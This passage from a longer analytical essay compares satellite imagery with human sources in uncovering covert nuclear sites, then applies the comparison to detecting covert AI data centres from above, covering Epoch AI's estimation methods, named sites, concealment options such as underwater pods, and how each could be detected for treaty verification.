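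Outside analysts quickly rebutted the claim. Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, studied more than a dozen satellite images from the previous ten years. The ground above the supposed halls looked untouched since 2004. Underground halls need ventilation, and the warm air should have melted patches of snow, but winter images showed no such patches. Baxter found no tunnel that trucks could use to deliver uranium, and none of the images showed a motor vehicle on the grounds.

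These arguments vary in strength. A dozen pictures in ten years could easily miss an occasional truck. Baxter also pointed out that the site had no electrical substation, but a small centrifuge plant like Fordow does not need a conspicuous one. The undisturbed ground is harder to explain, because excavating large halls usually leaves visible traces. Workers could have dug from inside a building and carried the soil away, but then the pictures should have shown trucks.

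The group's other evidence was weak too. It displayed a photograph of a heavy door, which it said had a lead lining to stop radiation. Uranium mostly emits alpha particles, which a few sheets of paper can stop, so an enrichment plant has little use for such a door. The door was also made by an Iranian company. The exiles replied that they had known this all along and that the company had made such doors for Lavizan-3. They demanded an immediate inspection and accused Iran of playing for time to destroy the evidence.

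Iran said the site made identity documents. Lewis, who published Baxter's analysis, and a colleague, Paul-Anton Krüger, found a recent visitor who confirmed this. A visitor might not notice a hidden basement, but the pictures gave independent reasons to doubt there was one. The check worked because the exiles had named an exact place and described features that others could look for. The negotiations continued and produced an agreement that July. The episode mainly hurt the exiles' credibility, which was already mixed because they had misidentified the purpose of Natanz, a mistake Lewis had complained about years before.

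The MEK, the group's armed wing, may also have influenced American estimates without the analysts' knowledge. In 2004 the CIA obtained documents that supposedly came from a laptop stolen from an Iranian nuclear weapons programme. Porter writes that an MEK member had given them to German intelligence, which considered him a doubtful source, and that the Americans who used them in a 2005 estimate apparently never learned this. He bases the claim on an account by Karsten Voigt, a former German foreign ministry official, of what German intelligence officers had told him. If the claim is true, analysts could have taken the documents as independent support for the exiles' public claims.

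Porter goes further and argues that the documents were forgeries, partly because they contained technical errors. This is much more doubtful. Real engineers make mistakes, and in 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. The records that Israel seized in 2018 also describe such an effort. This evidence makes the general picture in the laptop documents more believable, though it doesn't authenticate every page.

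### When analysts already know what to look for

A site's history can make innocent activity look suspicious. In a January 2021 image, analysts noticed a cover over an excavation near Sanjarian, an Iranian site that the seized records connect with past weapons work. They thought Iran was hiding something, but the cover and nearby cars belonged to a film crew, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?*. The institute corrected the mistake but did not blame the analysts for their suspicion, because Iran had often lied about its nuclear work.

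A tip can also help analysts find something real that they would otherwise overlook. Several North Asian officials told the same institute that North Korea had a test site for nuclear weapon explosives at Kumchang-ni, another spelling of Kumchang-ri, but did not give its exact location. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) describes how the institute searched the area on Google Earth and found a bunker beside a cleared patch of ground, only one kilometre from the empty tunnels. The ground had what looked like blast craters, 5 to 7.8 metres wide. Another group of imagery analysts had already labelled the place a missile launch site.

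The craters and protective earth banks fit an explosives test site better than a launch pad, and they independently support the officials' account. The institute still calls the identification only probable. It was searching for a test site when it found the bunker, so it could have made the same kind of mistake as the DIA in 1998. No outside inspector is known to have visited.

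## What the nuclear record shows about the two kinds of source

No firm public evidence shows that an informant gave any government its first lead to Tarmiya, Natanz, Al Kibar or Fordow. Satellite imagery probably revealed most of these sites first. But analysts seem to have needed inside information to work out what Tarmiya, Al Kibar and Fordow were for. They may have identified Natanz without it.

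### The cases side by side

The first four sites in the table belonged to states that had agreed to declare their nuclear plants. The governments that built the other four had no such duty at the time. An asterisk marks an entry that is uncertain or that published accounts dispute, and a dash marks a gap in the evidence. The last column gives the time from the start of construction until a government or private researcher had a firm idea of the site's purpose.

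| Site | First lead | Identification | Confirmation | Disclosure | Years to identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | Probably imagery* | Defector, with inspectors' photographs | Iraq's admission and later inspections | Iraq, July 1991 | About 5 |
| Natanz, Iran | Imagery and procurement data, or an Israeli source* | Imagery combined with other intelligence* | IAEA visit, February 2003 | Exile group, August 2002 | About 2* |
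| Al Kibar, Syria | Imagery, after a tip about the region, or intercepts* | Stolen photographs matched to satellite images | Images of the rubble, 2007; IAEA findings, 2011 and 2026 | Israeli air strike, 2007; American briefing, 2008 | 4 to 6* |
| Fordow, Iran | Probably imagery* | Probably a British agent* | IAEA visit, October 2009 | Iran's letter, then Western leaders, September 2009 | About 3* |
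| Yongbyon reactor, North Korea | Imagery of a known nuclear centre | Imagery | IAEA inspections | North Korea to the IAEA, 1992 | 2 or less* |
| Kalahari test site, South Africa | Soviet satellite or Soviet spy* | American imagery | IAEA measurements of the shafts | Soviet Union, August 1977 | — |
| Silo fields, China | Imagery | Imagery | Remarks by the American military | Private researchers, 2021 | — |
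| Dimona, Israel | Probably imagery* | Visiting scientist and photographs from the ground* | Former employee's photographs, 1986 | — | More than 2 |

Tarmiya has the clearest dates, since the Yugoslav builders started in 1986 and the defector arrived in 1991. The building at Al Kibar was visible in 2003, at least four years before Israel obtained the photographs of its interior. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that reconnaissance satellites had monitored the site since 2001, which would make the delay about six years. But American officials said they had picked out the building only in 2005 or later, so Hansen may be referring to archived pictures that nobody had studied.

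The length of the delay in discovering Fordow depends on which dates one accepts. Almost three years passed between the renewed building work of late 2006 and the Americans' firm conclusion about the site in 2009. If Iran's starting date is right and the British agent identified the plant in April 2008, the delay was less than a year. If the archive that Israel seized is genuine, work began as early as 2002, and the delay may have been as long as seven years.

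Much of the delay in identifying these sites came after analysts had noticed them. American analysts spotted Al Kibar a year or more before they knew it was a reactor, and they watched the mountain at Fordow for at least two years before they were confident about the tunnels. More frequent images would have shortened these delays only if they had shown something revealing before construction was covered.

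### First leads

The first lead sometimes comes from overhead imagery rather than inside information. Analysts found the reactor at Yongbyon and the Chinese silo fields this way, without any known help from insiders.

The evidence is weaker for plants that a state was trying to hide. Nobody has explained what first drew analysts to Tarmiya, or who told the Americans in 2005 to look near Deir ez-Zor. Israeli officials say their service found Natanz before the Americans did, and they hint at human sources. Each of these leads could have come from an agent. So the strong form may be true of some hidden plants, but no case in the table clearly supports it.

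Libya is stronger evidence that informants matter. According to Hansen, the United States could not establish the details of Libya's programme until it learned about the country's dealings with the Khan network, which sold centrifuge technology. The CIA had recruited a key figure in the network's supply ring by 2000. In 2003 American and British intelligence learned that the ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the authorities stopped and searched it in Italy. Within two weeks the first Western inspectors visited Libyan nuclear sites.

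Satellites play almost no part in Hansen's account of Libya, probably because there was little to photograph. By 2002 the Libyans had assembled only a few centrifuges. The agents exposed a trade and a programme rather than a particular building. Libya had already been negotiating for months to give up its weapons, and it showed the sites to the inspectors itself. A count of which source first led to each site therefore leaves out one of the greatest successes of human sources.

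### Working out what a site is for

The record gives much more support to the weaker claim, that imagery seldom establishes a site's purpose without inside information. A defector explained the purpose of Tarmiya, stolen photographs established that of Al Kibar, and a British agent probably explained that of Fordow. The private researchers who identified Natanz as a centrifuge plant combined imagery with information from confidential sources and what the exiles had said about the builders.

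The three clearest counterexamples are the reactor at Yongbyon, the Kalahari test site and the Chinese silos. Their builders did little to disguise them, and each had features that its purpose required. So the weak form holds for disguised plants, especially enrichment plants, but not for nuclear sites in general.

Counting stolen records as human sources makes no difference to the strong form, because stolen records did not supply the first lead at any of these sites. It matters more for the weak form, because human sources were decisive at three of the four hidden plants if stolen records count, but only at Tarmiya and Fordow if they don't, since Al Kibar is then excluded. If the anonymous accounts of an agent at Fordow are also wrong, Tarmiya is the only plant that a person clearly helped to identify by talking.

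It is therefore safer to say that analysts needed inside information than that they needed informants. Even with the stolen photographs of Al Kibar, they needed satellite images to identify the location.

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* in 2005. It calls human sources the "surest way" to find a hidden store of weapons or bomb material. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, and the radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, even without shielding. For production plants, however, the Academies expected technical means such as satellites and intercepts to provide most of the evidence.

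The report made an exception for centrifuges. A plant that makes enough uranium for ten bombs a year needs about 10,000 machines, 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, much like a large commercial building. Kemp (2014) also argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the properties of centrifuges make a secret programme extremely hard to detect.

The National Academies thought that hiding plutonium production was "practically impossible", because a reactor making ten bombs' worth a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, which infrared sensors on satellites could detect. By the time they published this, Syria had already put up most or all of the disguised building at Al Kibar. The reactor there was much smaller. The CIA's director thought it could make enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year, which by the same proportion means 25 to 50 megawatts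 of heat. It also never ran, so it gave off no heat. The National Academies may well have been right about working reactors, but governments that want to stop a reactor usually want to find it before it starts.

Human sources should also be more useful against production plants than against storage sites because, as the National Academies pointed out, many more people know about the plants. South Africa's bomb programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, not counting uranium miners and enrichment workers. The Academies estimated that even an experienced state would need several hundred people for a completely secret programme, and any one of them could expose it by talking. Yet thousands worked on Iraq's programme, and no defector is publicly known to have described Tarmiya until after the war.

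### What Baker counted

Baker looked at how the IAEA came to investigate undeclared facilities in four states. The investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the agency was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary inspections did not start any of the four investigations.

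This is good evidence that the IAEA depends on intelligence agencies, but weak evidence about the role of informants. The tips about North Korea's suspected waste stores, Natanz and Al Kibar all drew partly on satellite pictures. An informant may have contributed to any of them, but none is publicly known to have started with one. Baker attributes the agencies' success to a wider set of abilities, including spying, intercepting signals, watching supply chains and taking sharper pictures than outsiders could buy.

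Counting by state also hides differences between sites. Iran itself told the IAEA about Fordow. In North Korea, the agency's own samples raised suspicions before it saw the American pictures, and Baker credits the inspectors with that discovery elsewhere in the report. The agency's regular methods can show that something is missing from a state's accounts, but rarely where it went.

The sample is small and mostly old. Baker left out Libya, South Korea and Yugoslavia, which also pursued nuclear weapons while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the IAEA had not investigated secret facilities there in the same way. Nearly all the examples come from states where the Additional Protocol was not in force. Baker knew of no state that had tried to build a secret plant for making bomb material while under the protocol. This may mean the protocol deters cheating, that cheats avoid signing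 it, or that inspectors have missed a case.

When the IAEA relies on governments for information, it must wait until they decide to share it. In April 2008 its head complained that Israel and the United States had not told it about Al Kibar in time. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the national agencies and the inspectors, but that effective verification of arms control agreements depends on it.

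### Other studies of detection

Few researchers have counted how outsiders found individual secret sites. More have tested whether intelligence agencies correctly judged a country's whole programme, and those judgments affect where agencies look.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) examines 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. The Americans underestimated the weapons programme in 51.5 percent of assessments when the country had no power reactor running or under construction, compared with 14.8 percent when it had one. Miller argues that a civil nuclear programme helps foreign agencies because it involves regular purchases abroad, usually brings in inspectors, and gives the agencies buildings and scientists to watch. This fits Iraq and Syria, which had no power reactors and kept large nuclear projects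 secret for years.

But a civil programme did not make the American assessments much more accurate. They were correct 37 percent of the time for countries with power reactors and 33 percent of the time for countries without them. The main difference was in the type of error. Analysts had more to look at in countries with reactors, and they overestimated those countries' weapons programmes 48.1 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the others.

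A researcher writing in Good Authority found that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, whereas Miller's percentages imply about 21 underestimates and 18 overestimates. The two researchers also disagree about civil nuclear power, which the Good Authority article associates with more mistakes. They probably studied different assessments or defined errors differently. Miller warns that governments do not declassify documents at random and may have released too few of their underestimates. Neither result shows whether an error came from imagery, an informant or the analysts' own assumptions.

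Hansen, who worked for the American government for three decades and helped write its intelligence estimates, surveyed the record country by country instead of scoring it. He concluded that American intelligence had been right about secret nuclear programmes more often than not. His career might incline him to a favourable view, but he also describes many failures.

His account of India is especially useful because all the tests took place at the same site, Pokhran. In 1974 American analysts saw drilling there and thought the Indians were looking for water or oil. In 1995 they recognised preparations for a test, and American pressure helped to stop it. Three years later India's tests surprised them. The Indians had buried cables, worked mainly at night and returned vehicles to the same places every morning. The CIA apparently had no agent who knew about the tests, and eavesdroppers could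 not break the encryption. Some accounts say that satellite pictures from early May 1998 showed unusual activity, but that analysts were slow to study them.

The failure in 1998 shows that knowing the exact place is not always enough, and that analysts cannot count on one source working when another fails. A government that takes secrecy seriously will hide from satellites, screen its staff and encrypt its messages at the same time.

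### Why narrowing the search matters

Searching a whole country from above produces many false alarms, even with a very good test. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, one of which is a secret nuclear plant. A test based on satellite images flags the plant 95 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary buildings, or about 1,000 of them. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured such rates for secret nuclear plants.

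The test will produce about 1,000 false alarms, which is 1 percent of the 99,999 ordinary buildings. The chance that any one flagged building is the plant is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 99,999) ≈ 0.1 percent

Now suppose that a tip narrows the search to 20 buildings, including the plant. The test is no better than before, but it will produce only 0.19 false alarms on average, and the chance becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 19) ≈ 83 percent

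To get the same result across all 100,000 buildings without a tip, the test could wrongly flag only about one building in 500,000.

The second calculation assumes that the tip is right. If there is only an even chance that the plant is among the 20 buildings, a flagged building is the plant about 71 percent of the time. If only one such tip in ten is right, the figure falls to about 32 percent. Even an unreliable informant can be very useful if he names places that analysts can check, as the Iranian exiles did. But analysts who treat every tip as true are much more likely to accuse the wrong site.

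An intercepted call, a shipping address or a new road might also narrow a search, as an informant can. Analysts can also combine independent tests. If three tests each have the error rates above, and analysts keep only the buildings that all three flag, each remaining building has about a 90 percent chance of being the plant. But analysts are also more likely to miss the plant, because all three tests flag it only 86 percent of the time.

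In practice the tests are unlikely to be independent. An army depot with guards is also likely to have fences and its own power supply, so a site that shows all three signs of a secret plant may just be a depot. The DIA's case for a reactor at Kumchang-ri had this problem, since a military tunnel could explain most of the features that made the site look nuclear.

Even with a thousand false alarms, the search would be useful, because it would cut the number of buildings to examine by 99 percent. Analysts could then order sharper pictures or look for procurement records. The difficulty is mainly a lack of resources. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* argues that searching Iran without leads is hard because the country is so large and most countries have so few satellites. Inspectors could not visit 1,000 buildings either, and few governments would allow that many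 visits.

### What is missing from the record

Four hidden plants are too few for percentages to mean much. If new evidence showed that American analysts had identified Fordow from pictures and procurement data, the share of plants that needed inside information would fall from three in four to one in two. The cases also influenced one another. Western agencies looked for a second Iranian plant because they knew about the first, and before Iran finished Fordow, it had seen how outsiders exposed Natanz.

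The record also omits every plant that nobody has found, which particularly affects the delays. If a state started building a secret plant in 2015 and still has not been caught, the delay is already longer than any in the table but does not count towards the average.

Undiscovered plants can also distort the comparison between sources, in either direction. If states had built ten secret plants in deserts and ten in city warehouses, satellites might have found eight of the desert plants and informants two of the warehouses. Imagery would then get credit for eight of the ten known discoveries, although it had missed every plant in a city. Informants would look better than they are if the undiscovered plants were mostly in countries where defecting is hard.

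Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear secrets remain. A state that builds weapons for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know about them, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason does not cover states that stopped before they had a weapon, and Israel and South Africa, which did build weapons, were not quick to announce them. The second reason fits Syria, whose new government revealed an undeclared store to the IAEA in 2026, almost two decades after the air strike on the reactor. But this kind of disclosure can happen only after a government falls or changes its mind.

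Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* might help researchers estimate how many nuclear plants stayed secret and for how long. It covers 253 plants and records whether the state may have built each one in secret. If researchers added how outsiders found each plant, they could compare many more cases than the eight in the table. The dataset would still include only plants that eventually became known.

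Outsiders also have to judge the sources without seeing most of the evidence. The most detailed satellite pictures remain secret, so analysts may have noticed or understood a site earlier than anyone has said. Imagery may also be more useful today than it was in the old cases. Defense One reported in 2019 that the resolution of commercial images was roughly 900 percent better than 15 years earlier. Sharper images help most at sites where the useful evidence is outdoors, so they would have made little difference at Fordow.

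Governments conceal how they learned of undeclared sites, which makes it harder to compare human sources with imagery. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to expose violations but hold back for fear of revealing their sources and methods. International organisations can ease this problem if they can keep the intelligence secret. That secrecy helps inspectors but keeps the origin of a tip out of the public record.

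In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that governments may also stay silent because publicising violations can make them seem common and more threatening, which may weaken the rules that publicity is supposed to defend. Governments that understand this danger publicise some violations and keep quiet about others. The set of known cases therefore depends partly on which ones someone found it useful to announce.

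The secrecy probably hides informants more than satellites. Everyone knows that the United States has reconnaissance satellites, but naming an agent can get him killed, and Iran hanged the man it accused of revealing Fordow. An official protecting an agent can truthfully mention the satellite pictures and leave out the report that prompted them. But Israeli officials have been happy to advertise their spies' successes afterward.

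The conclusion about first leads is therefore less certain than the one about identification. Secret files could show that an agent gave the location of Al Kibar before anyone picked out the building in a picture, or that another agent drew attention to Tarmiya. Either finding would be the clear example that the strong form now lacks. Neither would change what the defector and the stolen photographs contributed later, when analysts had pictures of the buildings but did not know what was inside.

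## Finding an AI data centre from above

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of chips used to train and run AI models. Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the most advanced AI work. To enforce one, inspectors would have to find covert data centres, whose owners hide their existence or use from people entitled to know. A large data centre gives off so much heat that analysts can usually recognise it from above more easily than an enrichment plant. But the researchers who track these sites mostly learn where to look from announcements, news reports and other public sources, and the owner of a covert site would try to keep that information out of them.

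### What the equipment looks like

AI chips have to sit close together to exchange data quickly, which concentrates their heat. A standard rack of Nvidia chips is a little over 2 metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a non-profit research group that keeps a public database of these sites. Liquid flowing through metal plates carries heat from the chips and passes it to water, and outdoor equipment releases the heat into the air. Some sites use cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates, and others use air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators and blow air over their coils.

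Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation as three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. From above, a cooling tower looks like a block with a few large round fans, and a chiller looks like a box with a grid of smaller ones. Backup generators look like plain rectangular boxes in a row beside the building. American substations are usually open grey slabs covered with electrical equipment. In China, a substation often has its own building, with only the cables visible.

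### How Epoch AI finds a site

The first lead usually comes from a company announcement, a news report, another database or social media. Epoch AI learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times, for example. After reading that some of them were in Madison County, its researchers looked through satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and found buildings there that could be data centres. They compared these with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. When images are not enough, the researchers use AI tools to search documents such as building permits for an address.

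Imagery occasionally provides the first lead. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. But they were already studying a place where companies build data centres, much as American analysts were already watching Yongbyon when a new reactor appeared there.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes this work, but "hidden" overstates how secret most of the sites are. American builders have to apply for local permits, and the diesel generators alone normally require an air-quality permit. The applications may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the capacity of each generator.

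### From fans to computing power

Once the researchers have located a site, they estimate how much electricity its computers can use, which they call IT power. They measure the fans and count the cooling units in images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then gives the capacity of each unit. The formula is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

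The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30.1 megawatts per tower, or 210.5 megawatts in all. A permit document allows a check, because it puts the towers' combined water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers' capacity is

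144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but they measure cooling capacity, not the power that the computers use (IT power). Epoch AI normally assumes that a Google site's total power is 1.2 times its IT power and that cooling capacity lies between the two. Cooling capacity should then be 1 to 1.2 times IT power, which gives 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts for each finished building, as if cooling capacity were about 2.7 times IT power, so an accurate count of fans was not enough to establish how much computing was inside. Google may have installed spare cooling, or Epoch AI may have preferred other evidence about the building.

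Manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be as much as double or half the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, although they had used the same figures to adjust the model. They calculate that an IT power estimate has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

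Analysts can make larger errors if they misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

The researchers estimate computing capacity by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance. Satellites can't see the chips, so the researchers often have to infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time. The chip type they assume greatly affects the estimate. Epoch AI gives three buildings at Omaha the same 79 megawatts, but estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first, 48,000 in the second and 111,000 in the third, which probably opened in mid-2026 with newer chips.

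Company statements can reduce the uncertainty. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six buildings with 618 megawatts were ready, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is 103 megawatts of IT power per building, the same figure the developer had given earlier. A covert site would have no such statements to compare with the images.

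### What the database leaves out

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It compared the capacity of the sites it had studied with a worldwide total based on chip sales. The interval is wide because both capacity figures are estimates.

The remaining 54 percent may reflect ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has yet examined, so it is not evidence of hiding. The researchers study the largest sites first, mostly in the United States, and generally leave out data centres that opened before 2024. They also miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant share of the world's AI chips.

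Coverage has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says the database began with 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's capacity. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some of this growth came from new construction, but much of it probably came from studying more sites. Hidden capacity could also exceed the uncovered share, because chips that a country made and installed in secret could be missing from both the database and the sales total.

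### Horinger, in Inner Mongolia

China publishes less about its data centres than the United States does, so Huawei's site at Horinger is a harder test of the method. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied its three zones, where Huawei had put up three-storey buildings that looked nearly identical except for the cooling equipment on their roofs. The roofs in two zones were crowded with this equipment, but those in the northern zone had held very little for at least six months, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the buildings there probably did not contain powerful AI chips.

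Four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. The images also showed that some of the buildings were running. Water vapour hung over at least one cooling tower, and several fans had coloured "ghosts" beside them. These appear only when a fan is moving, because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments. By August 2026 three of the buildings showed signs of operation.

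The researchers then needed information that was not in the images. Huawei's documents indicated that the site's servers were designed mainly for large AI models, and estimates of Huawei's sales suggested which chips were available when each building opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces the power figure to 170 megawatts for the three operating buildings because only about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding development area were reportedly in use. The occupancy figure covers the whole area, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier.

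Cottier and Bye estimated that the Horinger site had 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Their central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even the upper end of the interval is far below Colossus 2's capacity, so the conclusion that Horinger is much smaller is more reliable than the exact estimate of its size.

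The Horinger site was public knowledge. Construction followed an official ceremony in October 2023, and a local government notice reported the completion of the fourth building in September 2026. The case shows that analysts can measure a Chinese site with limited help from its owner, but it does not show that they could have found the site if the owner had concealed it.

### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026, checked company announcements against satellite images. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. An image from the previous day confirmed this, showing disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete. An image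 from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Its original opening date was also too optimistic, and it later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

Satellite images from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed construction yards at Ajman with fences, vehicles and storage units next to a power station. Nothing in the images pointed to a data centre. Someone who found the site then could not have guessed its purpose any better than the analysts who first saw tunnels at Fordow could guess theirs.

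The study identified three substations at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacity of two. The third was about the same size as one of these, which had a capacity of 150 megawatts, so the study inferred that it could supply about the same amount. This agreed with the utility's plans. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

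xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. The study calls this a clear violation. After residents complained, xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. The photographs revealed the extra turbines because someone had hired the aircraft to look at a site that was already publicly known.

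The Federation of American Scientists concluded that ordinary satellite imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", partly because of cost. Commercial pictures start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering a million square kilometres once would cost at least $15 million, and sharp new images cost much more. Cost would matter less to a government with its own satellites, but it could also have trouble recognising data centres. Designs vary between companies and countries, nearby substations may serve something else, and the buildings may be too generic to identify without a lead.

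Recognising a building surrounded by chillers is much easier than finding that building in a whole country. Epoch AI is describing the first task when it argues that large data centres are much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb programme, because their cooling systems are "hard to miss". The study, whose author had helped to label images for Epoch AI, describes the second task, so the two only seem to contradict each other.

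### If the owner wants to hide it

A secretive owner could avoid much of the risk of detection by using an existing building. Satellite images would then show no new foundations, which may reveal how many rows of racks the builders plan to install. In a converted factory, the chips could arrive in ordinary trucks and the power connection might already be there. The owner would still have to get rid of the heat, but factories also have cooling equipment and substations, so neither would necessarily look unusual.

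The backup generators are easier to leave out. They keep a commercial service running through power cuts, but an owner who cared more about secrecy could accept interruptions. Epoch AI finds that even among sites built openly, the largest increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand. Some designs also hide the cooling. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

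Another option is to build smaller sites, which can now hold a lot of computing power. The first building at Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power and an estimated 127,000 H100-equivalents. In mid-2024 the leading data centres had about 100,000. A single site near the size that Epoch AI often misses could therefore match the largest of two years earlier, if its owner could get the newest chips. An owner could also train one model across several sites, but the connections between them would add points of failure.

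Putting a data centre underground would hide the building but not its heat. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses about 150 megawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, so it would need large vents or a lot of water. The buried cooling pipes at Syria's Al Kibar reactor would have had to carry away perhaps a third of that heat or less. The owner could also discharge warm water into a river. American law restricts this, but a government building in secret could ignore such rules. Satellites with heat sensors might then detect the warm water, and grid records might show where the electricity was going.

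### Under the sea

In the most thorough study of a concealment method, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could train a large model with 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. They estimated that this would take 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Existing projects are far smaller. Microsoft kept a pod with 864 servers and no AI chips off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company operates about 800 servers off Hainan.

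Powering and cooling an underwater cluster would be manageable, because undersea cables already carry much larger loads and the sea absorbs the heat. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Fewer of Microsoft's underwater servers failed than equivalent ones on land, but sealing the pods would not prevent faults in the optical connections between chips. Technicians often fix these by unplugging or cleaning a part by hand. With the chips underwater, a state would need many spare connections or have to keep raising pods.

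Once the pods were running, satellites would probably not detect their heat. Teague and colleagues estimated the warming at the surface from the volume of water flowing past:

temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing)

A cubic metre of seawater takes about 4 million joules to warm by one degree. If a 200-megawatt cluster is 100 metres wide, the heat mixes through 10 metres of water and the current flows at 0.17 metres a second, the rise is

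200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3°C

Natural variation is at least that large, and coastal currents are usually faster. But in a calm lake, a 150-megawatt cluster could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be much easier to notice.

Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of a data centre's transformers, but only from within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres. They would generally have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so a recording would not be enough to identify a data centre.

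Teague and colleagues thought outsiders were much more likely to catch the project during construction or repairs. Only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the pods would need. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the pods. But a state that finished before an agreement took effect, or passed off the cable as part of another project, might escape notice at this stage.

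Teague and colleagues judged an underwater site less likely than an underground one or a data centre disguised as a factory, because repairs and deliveries would be much easier on land. This seems right, but they compared the options only briefly and did not calculate how detectable the land sites would be. Their findings therefore give more reason to dismiss underwater sites than to worry about any particular alternative.

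### Compared with nuclear plants

A large data centre has more in common with a working reactor than with a centrifuge plant. The National Academies described a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for ten bombs a year, and an equivalent reactor. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 500 times as much power as that plant and gives off more than half as much heat as that reactor. Its need for cooling makes it easier to recognise than Fordow or the halls at Natanz.

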